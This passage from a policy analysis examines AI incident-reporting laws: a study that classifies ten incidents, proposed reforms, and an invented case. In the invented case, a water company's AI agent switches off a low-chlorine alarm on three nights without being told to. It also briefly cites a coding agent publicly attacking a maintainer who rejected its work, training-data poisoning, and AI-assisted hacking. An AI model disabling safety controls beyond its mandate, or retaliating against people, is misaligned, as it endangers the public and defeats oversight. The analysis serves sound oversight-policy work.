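There are three possible results. "Escalate" calls for international coordination, "alert" for sharing information or offering support, and "discard" for no international response. The ten incidents divided as follows:

| Result | Incidents |
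|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-sponsored hacking with Claude Code; mass production of sexualised deepfakes with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian-funded influence campaign; deliberate contamination of chatbots' training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent's public attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
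| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot; military targeting systems; OpenAI's decision not to refer the Tumbler Ridge account |

The framework worked best for sudden, severe incidents with a clear AI cause, such as the hacking campaign, and less well for harms spread across many people. Gomez and colleagues trace such failures to four patterns in the design of existing rules.

The first is to require proof of harm for dangers that a developer can see only before the harm, such as the theft of a model. (The paper wrongly describes California's clause on theft as also covering property damage.)

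The second pattern is judging each incident alone. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, while the whole episode might rate 4 or 5.

Third, some legal thresholds are hard to apply. A developer can't easily turn "infringement of obligations" protecting fundamental rights into something its monitors can detect. California's numerical thresholds are clearer, but they can exclude a breach that causes psychological harm among 10,000 people.

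The last pattern is looking for a separate event when the problem is a continuing condition. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Such a condition has no start or end date. Constant reports of it would mean little, but without any reports the authority would not learn of it. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which monitor fraud against a normal level and escalate unusual increases. For instance, a developer might have to report a rise from 0.07% to 0.10%. Setting the limit in advance means nobody has to estimate the danger afterwards. But companies would first need common definitions and enough data to establish what is normal, and a normal level can itself be harmful.

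The test is better evidence of gaps in the rules than of the framework's accuracy, because Gomez and colleagues relied on their own judgement and acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. For example, they report that the deepfake and psychological harm cases both reached severity level 4, which the framework requires for escalation, once reviewers considered the harm in aggregate. They also report that neither case reached level 4 in any single category when measured against the numerical descriptions. A stricter reader could therefore have declined to escalate either.

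They also chose the incidents after the outcomes were known. The method usefully includes asking what evidence was available at different times, but the people answering knew what had happened next. The sample contains no routine, uneventful alerts, so it cannot show how many false alarms the framework would raise. The ten cases are also not entirely independent, since the influence campaign and the contaminated training data share an entry in the AI Incident Database. A stronger test would give several teams a mixture of harmful and harmless cases without telling them the outcomes.

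### Proposed reforms and the objections to them

GovAI was one of several groups that proposed changes to the reporting laws after the Hugging Face breach. In September 2026 it recommended that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also called for independent investigations of the most serious events, more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, rules on which data developers must preserve, and a pilot of safe harbours for early reports. Developers would have to plan repairs, show that they had made them and share the lessons. Preserving data matters most for hindsight bias, because nobody can reconstruct what staff knew at the time from logs that the company has since deleted.

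Under current laws, a company must decide whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk increased before it has to report. Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law and AI, object that the report is supposed to help answer those questions. They would require developers to report model thefts and losses of control even without harm, but other events could be reportable without involving either. They would also give agencies the power to refine the rules and investigate.

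An obvious objection is the volume of reports, especially if, as Sidhu and colleagues note, people have to read every one. Arnold and Llerena respond by asking for little at first. When an event needs attention quickly, the developer could send a short notice and supply the details after dealing with the problem, while less urgent events could go into periodic or combined reports. As a hypothetical example, if an authority received 2,000 notices a year and spent ten minutes on each, one person could read them all in about two months. If each were a full report that took ten hours to assess, the same number would occupy about twelve people for a year.

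Legal exposure is harder to deal with. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine some reports, and setting clear rules on confidentiality. They also warn against duties that apply only when a company carries out a risk assessment, because a company could avoid reporting by assessing less. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's law already gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports cheaper to file and setting common standards for them. They would also extend reporting to companies further down the supply chain, because a developer that releases its model's weights often can't see what happens to the model afterwards.

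The proposals still leave some tests vague. Arnold and Llerena want reporting to depend on what would most change the public's or the government's understanding of risk, and they suggest "unexpected" information as one candidate. That test is especially prone to hindsight bias, since a company's staff might honestly decide afterwards that they had expected a surprising event. The remedy would be to compare the event with predictions the company wrote down before testing its model.

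### One event from first alert to final class

This invented example shows how the seven choices could work together. A water company uses an AI agent to run its pumps and add chlorine. On Monday morning, an operator finds that the agent has switched off a low-chlorine alarm without being told to, and that the chlorine has been too low for 40 minutes.

Suppose the law requires a company to send a short notice within 24 hours whenever an agent switches off a safety alarm without being told to. The company would also have to classify the event as serious if the failure made someone seriously ill, or if the chance of that was at least 5%, judged from the state of the waterworks at the time.

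| Day | New information | Actual harm | Estimated chance of serious illness | Class | Logged reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alarm off, low chlorine for 40 minutes | None known | 2% | Not serious | First judgement |
| 4 | Two customers in hospital with stomach illness | Possible | 2% | Serious, provisionally | Possible harm |
| 7 | Chlorine was low for five hours; alarm also off on two earlier nights | Possible | 8% | Serious | New facts about the event |
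| 15 | Laboratory traces the illness to a restaurant | None | 8% | Serious | Harm ruled out; danger unchanged |

The company sends the notice on the first day because the event is on the always-report list. In the notice, it records the 2% estimate and the readings behind it, and notes that it doesn't know why the agent acted or whether the agent had done so before. Under a safe harbour, the authority can't treat the estimate as an admission of fault if it turns out to be wrong.

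The illnesses on day 4 change the field for actual harm but not the field for danger. A manager who has heard about them now thinks the chance of serious illness was 30%. The company keeps that figure on file but does not use it, because no new fact about the waterworks supports it.

The logs on day 7 do provide such facts. The company's procedure is to check the previous 90 days after any always-report event, so it would have found the earlier nights even if nobody had fallen ill. It groups the three nights into one incident with a count of three. It then asks six engineers at another company, who don't know about the illnesses, to estimate the danger. Three of them see only Monday's original file and answer 1%, 2% and 4%. The other three also see the new logs and answer 6%, 8% and 15%. The median answers are 2% and 8%, so the new facts appear to justify the higher class regardless of the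 outcome. Three people are a small panel, and the company should have asked more if either group's answers had fallen on both sides of 5%.

The comparison could also be skewed because the employee who prepared the file knew about the illnesses and might have selected the most alarming log entries. The company could reduce this risk by deciding in advance which readings go into every file.

On day 15 the possible harm disappears, but the classification stays the same because it no longer depends on the illnesses. If the logs had contained nothing new, the company could properly have changed it back to "not serious".

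Two months later, the company decides to classify any event in which an agent switches off an alarm as serious. It finds three older events that would now qualify. It leaves their original classes in place and adds the new class in a separate field, so anyone counting serious events can see that the rise came from the new rule.

If the rule had counted only harm, the same event would have been unreportable on Monday, possibly reportable on Thursday, and unreportable again after the laboratory result. The authority might then have closed the case even though the agent had switched off a safety alarm on three nights.
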